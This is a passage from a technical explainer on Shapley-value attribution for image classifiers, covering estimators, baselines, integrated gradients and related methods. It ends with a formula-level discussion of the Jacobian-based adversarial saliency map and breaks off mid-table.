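With more players, one can sample orders at random. Each sampled order takes $n+1$ evaluations and yields one marginal contribution for every player, and each player's average contribution approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a refinement that also uses the reverse of each sampled order. In the bird game, a single order and its reverse give the exact answer, because the eye contributes 0.2 in one order and 0.7 in the other. Other estimators sample from Owen's integral formula, which expresses the same average in terms of the probability that each player is present.

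KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, computes Shapley values by regression. It finds the $n$ numbers whose sums over the sampled sets best match those sets' scores, with the largest weights on very small and very large sets. Sampling each set together with its complement makes the regression converge much faster. This pairing helps because the scores of a set and its complement enter the Shapley formula with equal and opposite weights, so only the difference between them affects the result.

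*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to these differences and uses it to choose which pair to evaluate next. The paper compares seven estimators on 15 games, three of them image classifiers with 14 or 16 players, using budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. Averaged over the games, its method had the lowest error at every budget and in the best case matched the strongest competing estimator with about half as many evaluations. On the image games, its average rank ranged from 1.0 for a ResNet to 2.5 for DINOv2, a vision transformer. The extra calculation is worthwhile when an evaluation takes about a tenth of a second or longer. Results at the largest budgets are less impressive for small games, since 8,192 is half the number of sets that 14 players can form.

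Reported run times vary widely with the number of players, the network and the accuracy. *ShapDBM* (2026) reports 16 hours, or about 0.96 seconds per digit, for the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, with all 784 pixels as players. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) reports roughly an hour for 1,000 samples on larger photographs, to compute a matrix of values whose rows sum to the Shapley values.

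A third approach is to train a network to produce the attributions. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, built such an explainer, ViT Shapley, which outputs one number for each of an image's 196 patches. During training, the program masks a random set of patches, measures the classifier's output, and penalises the explainer if the numbers for the visible patches do not sum to the change in output from the fully masked image. It draws the sets with suitable weights and forces the total to satisfy completeness, so the exact Shapley values give the lowest possible penalty and do not have to be computed beforehand.

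Once trained, ViT Shapley took about 10 milliseconds per image. KernelSHAP with paired sampling took between 30 minutes and two hours per image to converge, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations. Training the ViT Shapley explainer took 0.8 days for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and 2.5 days for a set of X-rays. On comparable hardware, ViT Shapley would take less total time than KernelSHAP on ImageNette, including training, after about 10 to 40 photographs.

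ViT Shapley gives up some accuracy for its speed. On 100 ImageNette photographs, its estimates had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged KernelSHAP values for the correct class, and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. That is good enough to find the main regions of an image, but small differences between patches are not reliable.

### Images unlike anything in training

Most of the contexts in the formula are images that no camera would produce. A classifier trained on whole photographs may respond to a photograph of a bird with parts greyed out in ways that reveal little about how it recognises birds.

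Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, show that a classifier's score for a partly grey image can reflect the shape of the grey area as well as the visible pixels. Their classifier recognised a photograph of a bird with a probability of at least 0.99 and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. They searched for an order of revealing the bird's pixels on a grey background that would make the classifier answer "frog". With this order, the probability of "frog", averaged over the number of visible pixels, rose to about 0.71, even though every visible pixel came from the bird. They had optimised the order to mislead the classifier, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders, so the result does not show that typical contexts are this misleading.

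Gupta and colleagues say that trained image networks usually cope well with masked inputs. Measurements by Covert and colleagues support this only for light masking. They removed random patches and measured how much the predictions changed from those for the full image. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most removal methods changed the predictions little. Beyond that, the predictions of classifiers without special training changed increasingly. The Shapley value weights all set sizes equally, so about three quarters of its weight lies in this range, where the claim is more doubtful.

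To address this, they fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images so that its predictions with patches missing stayed as close as possible to those for the full image. They removed patches by making the transformer's attention layers ignore them, which requires no replacement colour. After fine-tuning, this worked about as well as setting the patches to zero, so the training mattered more than the type of mask.

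Fine-tuning also means that the attributions describe the fine-tuned classifier, which can differ from the original on unusual inputs. The difference may be small for an ordinary photograph, but an adversarial perturbation exploits a weakness of one particular network, which the fine-tuned copy may not share. Analysts of an attack avoid this problem when they use the original photograph as the baseline, because every patch then comes from either the original or the perturbed image and none is missing.

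### What should fill the gaps

The baseline affects the result even if the classifier handles masked images well, because completeness requires the patches' values to sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. If a blurred version of the bird photograph still scores 0.3, the values sum to 0.6 instead of 0.9. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of replacement could matter on Imagenette, although they cite earlier work on beer reviews in which replacing words with an average had little effect.

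One reply is to avoid a single baseline and average over plausible contents for the missing patches, given the visible ones:

$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random image and $X_S$ is its visible part. Averaging in this way is called *conditional sampling*. If only the beak is visible, the average is over images that could contain such a beak. A generative model can supply these images, but Covert and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier under their fine-tuning outputs exactly this average, computed for probabilities. Training on masked images can thus answer both the objection about unfamiliar images and the one about the baseline.

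Conditional sampling has a drawback of its own, which a small case of Kwon and Zou's formula for linear models makes clear. Take two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and a model that uses only the second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. At $(1, 1)$, knowing only $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, because $x_1$ is evidence about $x_2$. Knowing $x_2$ gives 1, with or without $x_1$. The Shapley values are

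$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.6) = 0.7$$

The first input gets a Shapley value of 0.3 although the model ignores it. Its gradient is zero, and an attacker could set it to any value without changing the output. With a fixed baseline, its Shapley value would also be zero.

The same problem can affect photographs. Covert and colleagues observe that ViT Shapley often highlights background that accompanies a class, such as the face of a man holding a tench, a kind of fish. They conclude that the classifier is prone to relying on such cues. They may be right, but under conditional sampling a patch can also get credit because it makes a fish more likely to be present, even if the original classifier never uses the patch. Settling this would require changing the face and measuring the original classifier's response.

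### Whether every set size should count equally

Kwon and Zou object mainly to the equal weights given to set sizes, because some sizes may carry more information about a prediction than others, and a plain average dilutes them. To measure this, they rank the inputs by attribution, reveal them from the top down, and add up how far the expected prediction is from the full one at each step. A lower total means a better ranking. For a linear model with 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the total was 1.65 for the Shapley value and 1.49 for the leave-one-out effect, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.06. Their method, WeightedSHAP, searches for the weights that minimize this total, and it reached 0.77.

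They do not recommend using the leave-one-out effect by itself because it was the hardest quantity to estimate. Its estimation error was 9.23, compared with 6.16 for the Shapley value and 7.90 for WeightedSHAP. Averaging over sizes reduces the noise, but they argue that weighting all sizes equally loses too much information.

In the bird game, $\Delta_0$, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the eye are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. Equal weights give the eye 0.45, and weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give it about 0.58. The beak gets the same, so with the unequal weights the attributions sum to 1.15 rather than 0.9, and completeness fails. Liu and colleagues describe weightings that restore completeness by fixing the total in a regression. One of them doubles the weight of a set with each additional player. In the bird game it gives 0.48 to the eye and the beak and −0.06 to the sky, which breaks the null player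 axiom. Shapley's proof implies that any weighting other than equal weights must break at least one of the four axioms.

There is little evidence that different weights help with images. Kwon and Zou's main experiments use tabular data and decision trees. WeightedSHAP chooses from 13 sets of weights, including the equal ones, by the same measure on which they then compare it with the Shapley value, so it cannot do worse on that measure. It also did better on other measures, such as accuracy with only a few inputs revealed. For images, they show a few MNIST digits, selected because the two methods differed strongly on them. In one, the Shapley value missed the last stroke of a nine, the stroke that distinguishes it from a zero.

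Results for vision transformers are evidence against putting all the weight on the complete image. Covert and colleagues deleted patches from ImageNette photographs, from highest to lowest attribution, and averaged the probability of the correct class over the deletions, so lower scores are better. ViT Shapley scored 0.691, the plain gradient 0.808 and the leave-one-out effect 0.917, barely better than the 0.951 for a random order. The comparison is not quite even, because they computed the leave-one-out effects by setting patches to zero, while the test used the fine-tuned classifier with masked attention. The test also deletes many patches in succession, which favours a method that averages over images with many patches missing.

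## From one context to many: the formulas that link gradients and Shapley values

The leave-one-out effect is a patch's effect in the complete image, while the Shapley value averages the patch's effect over every set of other patches. Both can be calculated from the slope of one smooth function. *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced this function to help calculate the values of large games. The leave-one-out effect is the slope at one corner of the function's domain, and the Shapley value is the average slope along the diagonal.

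### Owen's extended game

In the games of the previous section, a patch is either present or missing. Owen's extension gives each patch $i$ a probability $z_i$ of being present, independently of the others. The extended game is the expected score:

$$F(z) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} u(S) \prod_{j \in S} z_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - z_j)$$

If every probability is 0 or 1, only one set is possible and $F$ equals that set's score. Between these corners, $F$ is linear in each probability separately, hence the name *multilinear extension*. Its slope in the direction of $z_i$ is therefore just the difference between its values at $z_i = 1$ and $z_i = 0$:

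$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(R \cup \{i\}) - u(R)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the random set of other patches that are present. The slope is the patch's average marginal contribution, and the other patches' probabilities determine which contexts are included in the average. If those probabilities are all 1, the only context is the rest of the complete image, and the slope is the leave-one-out effect, $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$. If they are all 0, the slope is the effect of adding the patch to an empty image. If they are all one half, every context is equally likely, and the slope is the Banzhaf value, as Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*.

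Now give every patch the same probability $t$ and let $t$ rise from 0 to 1. The average slope along this diagonal is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}(t, \dots, t)\, dt = \int_0^1 \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]\, dt$$

To see why, let each patch arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders of arrival are equally likely, as in Shapley's definition. When patch $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$, so the expected change in score is the slope at $(t, \dots, t)$. Averaging this slope over $t$ gives the average change over all orders. The weights also match, because the integral of $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$ from 0 to 1 is $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$, the weight of a context with $s$ patches in the Shapley formula.

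If the eye is present with probability $e$ and the beak with probability $b$, the extension of the bird game is $F = 0.2e + 0.2b + 0.5eb$. Its slope in $e$ is $0.2 + 0.5b$, which is 0.7 when the beak is certainly present, 0.2 when it is certainly missing, and 0.45 on average along the diagonal.

Integration by parts gives the exact gap between the two measures:

$$\big[u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})\big] - \phi_i = \int_0^1 t \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j}(t, \dots, t)\, dt$$

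The leave-one-out effect therefore differs from the Shapley value by a weighted sum of the patch's interactions with the other patches. In the bird game, the only interaction is 0.5, so the gap is 0.25. The gap is zero if the patch doesn't interact with any other patch or if its positive and negative interactions cancel. Unlike those of a ReLU network, these mixed second derivatives need no smoothing, because $F$ is a polynomial.

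Okhrati and Lipani (2020) estimate Owen's integral by sampling in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*. They raise the probability of including each feature from 0 to 1 in equal steps, draw random sets at each step, and average the marginal contributions. A variant also uses the complement of each set. In their tests on small neural networks, the estimates varied less than those from random orders. Liu and colleagues sample only the interior of the diagonal, because each slope at the two ends is a single marginal contribution that they can compute exactly.

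### Why this is not the network's gradient

Owen's formula averages derivatives of $F$, whose variables are probabilities, whereas a saliency map is a gradient of the network's score $S_c$ with respect to pixel values. The Shapley value is therefore not an average of saliency maps. Lowering $z_i$ from 1 to 0.99 removes the patch from one image in a hundred and leaves it intact in the other 99. A gradient saliency map measures how the score responds when a pixel in a single image becomes very slightly darker or brighter.

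In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) make the distinction explicit. They train a compact model of the extended game for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Its only inputs are variables that indicate which parts of the graph are present, so it takes no raw features.

The two slopes can be far apart. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ from the discussion of saturation, with one player and a baseline of 0. At $x = 1$, the extended game is $F(z) = 0.993z$, whose slope is 0.993 everywhere, while the network's derivative at $x = 1$ is 0.034.

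The two gradients are equivalent only when the network's score is itself multilinear in the pixel values. If $x'$ is the baseline image, $F(z)$ then equals the score of an image in which each pixel has moved a fraction $z_i$ of the way from $x'_i$ to $x_i$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For such a function, the leave-one-out effect is the gradient times the pixel's distance from the baseline. For an ordinary network, averaging over the diagonal gives the Shapley value only if the step removes the pixel completely instead of changing it slightly.

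### Two opposite functions with the same Shapley values

Two functions of two pixels reproduce the contrast between the two bird games and also have gradients to compare:

$$\mathrm{AND}(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2, \qquad \mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

Let the image be $(1,1)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$. Both functions output 1 for the image and 0 for the baseline. Both are also multilinear, so the network's gradient equals the game's gradient.

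The gradient of AND is $(x_2, x_1)$, which is $(1,1)$ at the image. The gradient of OR is $(1-x_2, 1-x_1)$, which is $(0,0)$ at the image. Along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2 = t$, the derivative for either pixel is $t$ for AND and $1-t$ for OR. Both derivatives average one half, so both functions have Shapley values $(0.5, 0.5)$.

At this image, setting one pixel to 0 takes AND from 1 to 0 and leaves OR at 1. Reducing one pixel by 0.1 lowers AND by 0.1 and again has no effect on OR. Reducing both pixels by 0.1 lowers AND by 0.19 and OR by only 0.01. Reducing either pixel is therefore enough to lower AND, while OR falls only if both are reduced. The Shapley values do not show this difference.

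Changing the weights would not give AND and OR different attributions as long as the attributions satisfy completeness and symmetry. Both functions treat their two pixels alike and rise from 0 to 1, so these two axioms force the attributions to be $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both cases. One remedy is to give up completeness, as WeightedSHAP does. Another is to also report the interaction, which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

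Changing the baseline can also distinguish the two functions. Sarpong and Commey point out that with a baseline of $(1,0)$, the attributions for AND at $(1,1)$ become $(0,1)$, because only the second pixel differs from the baseline. The same baseline gives $(0,0)$ for OR, whose output is already 1 there. But this baseline keeps the first pixel at its value in the image, so the second pixel's effect is measured in only one context.

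The gradient has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show whether pixels are redundant or irrelevant. At $(1,1)$ it is $(0,0)$ both for OR and for a constant function that outputs 1. The Shapley values distinguish the two cases, since each pixel gets 0.5 for OR and 0 for the constant function.

With more pixels, the Shapley value can depend mostly on a small part of the diagonal. For an AND of ten pixels, the derivative with respect to each pixel is $t^9$ on the diagonal, and about 65 per cent of each pixel's value of 0.1 comes from $t$ above 0.9, where most of the other pixels are present. For an OR of ten pixels, each pixel's value is also 0.1, but the same share comes from $t$ below 0.1, where most of the other pixels are absent.

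### Splitting each pixel into many players

Suppose an analyst splits each pixel into $m$ equal parts and treats each part as a separate player. Each part that joins moves its pixel by $1/m$ of the distance from the pixel's baseline value to its actual value. The parts of all the pixels join in random order.

With many parts, a random order brings in all the pixels at nearly the same rate. When a fraction $t$ of all the parts has joined, each pixel has received about a fraction $t$ of its own. The image is then close to $x' + t(x - x')$, a point on the straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The next part of pixel $i$ changes the score by about $(x_i - x'_i)/m$ times the derivative at that point. Adding up the pixel's $m$ parts, and letting $m$ grow without limit, gives

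$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

This is the formula for *integrated gradients*. Game theorists call it the *Aumann-Shapley value*, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with infinitely many players. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) writes it as the marginal contribution of an infinitely small player to a perfect sample containing a proportion $t$ of all players, averaged over $t$.

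The integrated gradients formula closely resembles the one for removing a single pixel, which also averages a derivative while the pixel fades. When only one pixel is removed, the others keep their values from the photograph, but integrated gradients fades them all at the same rate, so each derivative comes from a uniformly faded copy of the photograph. It thus changes the step and the context together. Unlike the Shapley value, it includes no image with the beak intact and the eye missing.

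*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes the same limit geometrically. Changing whole pixels one at a time from their baseline values to their image values traces a walk along the edges of a cube, from the baseline corner to the image corner. With smaller steps, random walks concentrate around the diagonal between those corners, provided the function is reasonably regular.

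### When splitting changes the answer

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Each pixel alone gives an output of 0 and both together give 1, so the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$. Integrated gradients gives

$$IG_1 = \int_0^1 2t \cdot t\, dt = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad IG_2 = \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \frac{1}{3}$$

The first pixel's share rises gradually as each pixel is divided into more parts. With $m$ parts per pixel, the share is $2/3 - 1/(6m)$, which is 0.5 for whole pixels, about 0.58 for halves and 0.65 for tenths.

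The Shapley value uses the function only at the four corners, where each pixel is 0 or 1. At those points $x_1^2$ equals $x_1$, so the attributions are the same as for AND. Integrated gradients also depends on the function's values between the corners, where the square makes the output rise more steeply in the first pixel. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and image only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single variables. AND and OR meet this condition, so integrated gradients also gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both. Image classifiers generally do not meet it.

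The two-pixel ReLU function from the discussion of gates, $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, shows another difference between Shapley values and integrated gradients. At $(0.6, 0.5)$ the output is 0.1. Neither pixel can open the gate alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.05. On the straight path from $(0,0)$, the gate opens at $t = 0.909$, and integrated gradients gives about 0.055 to the first pixel and 0.045 to the second, in proportion to the pixel values. Theorists of cost sharing treat this proportionality as an axiom for functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. Together with additivity, the null player condition and independence from units of measurement, it uniquely determines the Aumann-Shapley value.

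Both methods extend Shapley's original rule and satisfy completeness. According to Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, which extension to use is one of the choices that Shapley's uniqueness proof leaves open. The choice depends partly on whether half-faded pixels are a meaningful comparison. These intermediate values matter if the analyst wants to know how the score changes with a pixel's brightness, but are irrelevant if only the presence or absence of a patch matters.

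The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that integrated gradients avoids the exponential computation of Shapley values. Using 200 points on the path takes 200 backward passes, however many pixels the image has. But the model must be differentiable, which rules out models such as ensembles of decision trees.

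### Noise and many baselines

SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the image to cover more contexts without a baseline, though the noise changes the pixel itself as well as its neighbours. For the ReLU function, adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel turns the derivative's jump from 0 to 1 into a gradual rise. The average derivative is about 0.24 at $(0.6, 0.3)$ and 0.76 at $(0.6, 0.5)$, where the plain gradient is 0 and 1.

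For AND and OR at $(1,1)$, the average derivatives remain 1 and 0 because each derivative is linear in the other pixel, so zero-mean noise cancels out. Averaging over contexts can therefore preserve the difference between these two functions.

*Expected gradients* averages integrated gradients over many baselines, usually other images from the dataset. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the closely related *GradientSHAP* as

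$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\right]$$

where $x'$ is a random baseline and $t$ a random number between 0 and 1. In the version that Cedro and Chlebus (2026) describe in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, the program also adds Gaussian noise to the image. They note that treating the result as a Shapley value relies on independent features and nearly linear behaviour between baseline and image.

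With several baselines, the attributions for AND and OR can differ even though the method satisfies completeness. Suppose the baseline is $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ with equal probability. Each pixel then gets 0.375 for AND and 0.125 for OR. The attributions sum to 0.75 for AND and 0.25 for OR because the average output over the baselines is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR. The choice of baselines thus affects how much of the original context the average keeps.

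The table below compares the methods by the size of the step and the values of the other pixels. *Occlusion* replaces a pixel or region with a baseline value and leaves everything else unchanged, so its result is the leave-one-out effect. The last two columns give the score of each pixel at $(1,1)$. Expected gradients uses the four equally likely baselines, and methods that need a single baseline use $(0,0)$.

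| Method | Change in the pixel | Values of the other pixels | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Infinitesimal | As in the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Infinitesimal, then multiplied by the pixel's value | As in the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | Complete removal | As in the photograph | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Infinitesimal | Random values around those in the photograph | 1 | 0 |
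| Integrated gradients | Small steps adding up to the full distance from the baseline | Faded by the same fraction towards one baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected gradients, GradientSHAP | Small steps from each of many baselines | Faded towards each baseline in turn | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | Complete removal | Every combination of present and missing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two methods in the same row of contexts can still disagree about a real photograph because they use different step sizes. This disagreement doesn't appear with AND and OR, because the effect of each pixel is exactly linear.

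### One context that grows

An analyst can also follow a single sequence of contexts instead of averaging over all of them. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) introduces MoXI, a method for finding a small group of patches that together make a classifier confident. MoXI starts from a fully masked image and repeatedly reveals the patch that most raises the probability of the correct class, given the patches already visible.

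For a visible set $A$ and a candidate patch $b$, the gain is

$$u(A \cup \{b\}) - u(A) = \big[u(\{b\}) - u(\varnothing)\big] + \big[u(A \cup \{b\}) - u(A) - u(\{b\}) + u(\varnothing)\big]$$

The first bracket is the patch's effect on an empty image, called the *self-context* Shapley value. The second is the patch's interaction with the visible set. For OR, each pixel has a self-context value of 1. Once one pixel is visible, the second pixel's interaction with it is −1, so the second pixel's gain is 0 and the search can skip it as redundant.

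A second search starts from the complete photograph and at each step removes the patch whose loss lowers the probability the most. The first step measures the leave-one-out effect, and each later step measures patches in an image that already lacks the ones removed before. For OR, removing the first pixel has no effect, but then removing the second lowers the output by 1, whereas a leave-one-out map would show 0 for both.

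For an image of 196 patches, either search needs at most 19,306 evaluations, whereas exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, one per class, with a small vision transformer. When MoXI chose which 4 per cent of the patches to reveal, or about eight, the classifier recognised 90 per cent of the photographs. Revealing the patches with the highest estimated Shapley values gave 25 per cent, and two common heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and attention rollout, gave 2 and 4 per cent respectively. In the removal test, masking a tenth of each photograph in MoXI's order lowered accuracy to 16 per cent, while the two heat-map methods left it at about 79 per cent.

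MoXI's large advantage over Shapley values comes partly from the test. MoXI chooses each patch to raise the classifier's confidence when that patch is revealed, and the test measures accuracy as patches are revealed. The Shapley estimates, computed from 200 random contexts, rank patches one by one and are not meant to find the best small group. A somewhat more independent check used the same removal order but added noise or fog to the patches instead of masking them. Corrupting MoXI's patches again lowered accuracy more than corrupting those chosen by the other methods.

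An experiment with images of four handwritten digits isolates the effect of redundancy. The correct answer was the sum of the distinct digits, so a repeated digit added no information. Once two or three digits were visible, MoXI's choices gave higher accuracy than choices based on Shapley values or self-context values alone.

The two searches also select different parts of a photograph. In the published examples, the patches needed to reach the right class included some background, while those whose removal destroyed the classification lay mostly on the object. Neither group necessarily reflects how the network classifies the complete photograph. A search for high confidence may also select patches because a mostly masked image is unfamiliar to the network, as with Gupta and colleagues' bird that was classified as a "frog".

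### A path chosen by the classifier's response

Along the straight path used by integrated gradients, the classifier's confidence often rises quickly and then stays nearly constant. Gradients from the flat part still count towards the total, which can make the map noisy. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGMA, which builds a path from the classifier's responses and needs no baseline.

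SIGMA starts at the photograph. At each step, it generates a random pattern that raises some pixels and lowers others by the same amount, and measures the classifier's confidence in the original class with the pattern added and with it subtracted. It then moves the image a little in whichever direction lowers that confidence, and computes the gradient at the new point. It stops when the confidence falls below 1 per cent.

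If $p_k$ is the confidence after step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient there, the attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{p_{k-1} - p_k}{\sum_j g_{k,j}}\, g_{k,i}$$

Steps where confidence falls a lot therefore count more, and the attributions add up to the total fall in confidence. Henry and colleagues average these attributions over seven random paths.

Completeness guarantees less for SIGMA than for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients multiplies each derivative by the distance that its own pixel moves, so the products add up to the change in score. SIGMA multiplies all the derivatives at a step by one common factor. A pixel with a positive derivative therefore gets the same credit whether the step made it darker or brighter, even though darkening it would tend to lower the confidence and brightening it would tend to raise it. The scaling makes the total correct but does not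 ensure that each pixel's share equals its effect along the path.

Henry and colleagues evaluated the maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by revealing pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and measuring how quickly confidence recovered. SIGMA scored 0.60 on ResNet50, 0.60 on InceptionV3 and 0.56 on MobileNetV2, compared with 0.53, 0.56 and 0.55 for integrated gradients. On a vision transformer, integrated gradients scored 0.76 and SIGMA 0.75. The best alternative path method scored within 0.01 of SIGMA on ResNet50.

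Results on images with expert annotations were also mixed. In X-rays of baggage, the highest attribution fell inside the marked region in 58 per cent of SIGMA's maps and 23 per cent of those from integrated gradients. In lung scans, it did so in 58 per cent of SIGMA's maps and 94 per cent of those from integrated gradients. Agreement with an annotation shows that a map highlights what an expert marked, but the classifier may rely on something else.

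Gradients can be useful even where the classifier's confidence is nearly flat. For a photograph of a ladybird, gradients from the steep part of SIGMA's path scored 0.92 on the revealing test. Those from the flat part, which is near the photograph and has high confidence, scored 0.69, and a random order scored 0.42.

SIGMA's paths end at images that people still recognise but the classifier gets wrong. Henry and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks. The classifier ended up labelling some of the "goldfish" images as sharks or turtles. The contexts along these paths are slightly altered versions of the whole photograph, whereas the Shapley value's contexts have entire patches missing.

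## Choosing pixels to attack by their gradients: the adversarial saliency map

Papernot and colleagues, whose small AND network appeared earlier, designed the *adversarial saliency map*, which ranks pixels by how much a small change to each would help turn the classifier's answer into a chosen wrong one. A targeted attack has to raise the chosen class's score above all the others, but a saliency map of one class score doesn't show how a pixel affects the other scores. Their map therefore uses the derivatives of every class output.

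### Derivatives for every class

The map starts from the *Jacobian*, a table of the derivative of every class output with respect to every input pixel at the current image. For a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit and ten possible classes, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries. An ordinary saliency map uses only the 784 entries for one class.

Let $O_k$ be the output for class $k$, which may be a logit or a probability, and let $t$ be the target class. Each pixel gets two numbers:

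$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial O_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{\partial O_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The *target slope* $\alpha_i$ is the rate at which the target's output rises as the pixel gets brighter. The *rival slope* $\beta_i$ is the same rate for all the other outputs added together. The pixel's score is

$$Q_i = \begin{cases} \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{if } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

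A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. Its score is the product of the magnitudes of these two slopes, so a pixel with slopes of 2 and −2 scores 4, and one with slopes of 3 and −1 scores 3. A companion map reverses both sign conditions and ranks pixels to darken. The two maps therefore keep the direction of each change, which Simonyan and colleagues discarded by taking absolute values.

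### Probabilities make the rival slope redundant

Papernot and colleagues define the map for a network whose outputs are probabilities. Probabilities always add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero, and

$$\beta_i = -\alpha_i, \qquad Q_i = \alpha_i^2 \ \text{ wherever } \alpha_i > 0$$

When the map uses softmax probabilities, which sum to one, the condition on the other classes holds whenever the condition on the target does. The score of each pixel that meets these conditions is then the square of the target's gradient. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the map ranks pixels exactly as the plain gradient of the target's probability would, with negative values set to zero. The other classes affect the ranking only because the softmax derivative includes all the logits.

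In their experiments, however, Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits, the values of the ten neurons just before the softmax. They explained that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the map less accurate. They also noted that the logits do not add up to one, so a rise in the target's value need not lower the others. With logits, the separate condition on the rivals can therefore exclude some pixels that raise the target's value.

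Later measurements support part of this reasoning. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) tracked the target class's outputs along straight lines from ordinary images to adversarial ones, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. An objective built on the softmax output had an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the adversarial one. The slope at the original image therefore predicts later changes much better for the logit than for the softmax objective. The paper measured whole perturbations, so this may not hold for single pixels.

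### Which rivals matter

Computing the map from logits creates another problem, because raising all the logits equally can change the map without changing any probability. Suppose brightening a pixel changes the target's logit with a slope of 2 and each of two rivals' logits with a slope of −1. The rivals' slopes sum to −2, so the pixel scores 2 × 2 = 4. Another pixel has slopes of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which are each 1.5 higher. It has the same effect on the probabilities, but its rivals' slopes sum to +1, so it scores 0.

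The map can also give a positive score to a pixel that works against the attack. Take the earlier photograph with logits of 4 for bird, 2 for cat and 1 for dog, and let cat be the target. Brightening one pixel changes the logits with slopes of 2 for bird, 1 for cat and −4 for dog. The target slope is 1 and the rival slope is −2, so the pixel scores 2. But the bird logit rises faster than the cat logit, and the probability of cat falls, with a slope of about −0.07. The rival slope is negative only because of dog, which started with a probability of just 4 per cent.

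Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, objected that the logit map treats all changes in the logits as equally important, regardless of how much they change the softmax output. They found it perhaps surprising that the method worked on ordinary networks at all.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, corrected this by weighting each rival's derivative by its current probability:

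$$\beta_i^{W} = \sum_{k \neq t} P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}$$

In the bird example, the weighted rival slope is about +1.5, so the pixel now scores 0. With these weights, the two sign conditions guarantee that a small enough increase in the pixel raises the target's probability, which the original conditions on the logits did not guarantee. Because the weights depend on the whole image, the correction also ties the ranking more closely to that image.

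### Pairs of pixels

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so they scored pairs. They added the slopes of two pixels before applying the conditions, and illustrated the idea with these numbers:

| | Target slope | Rival slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
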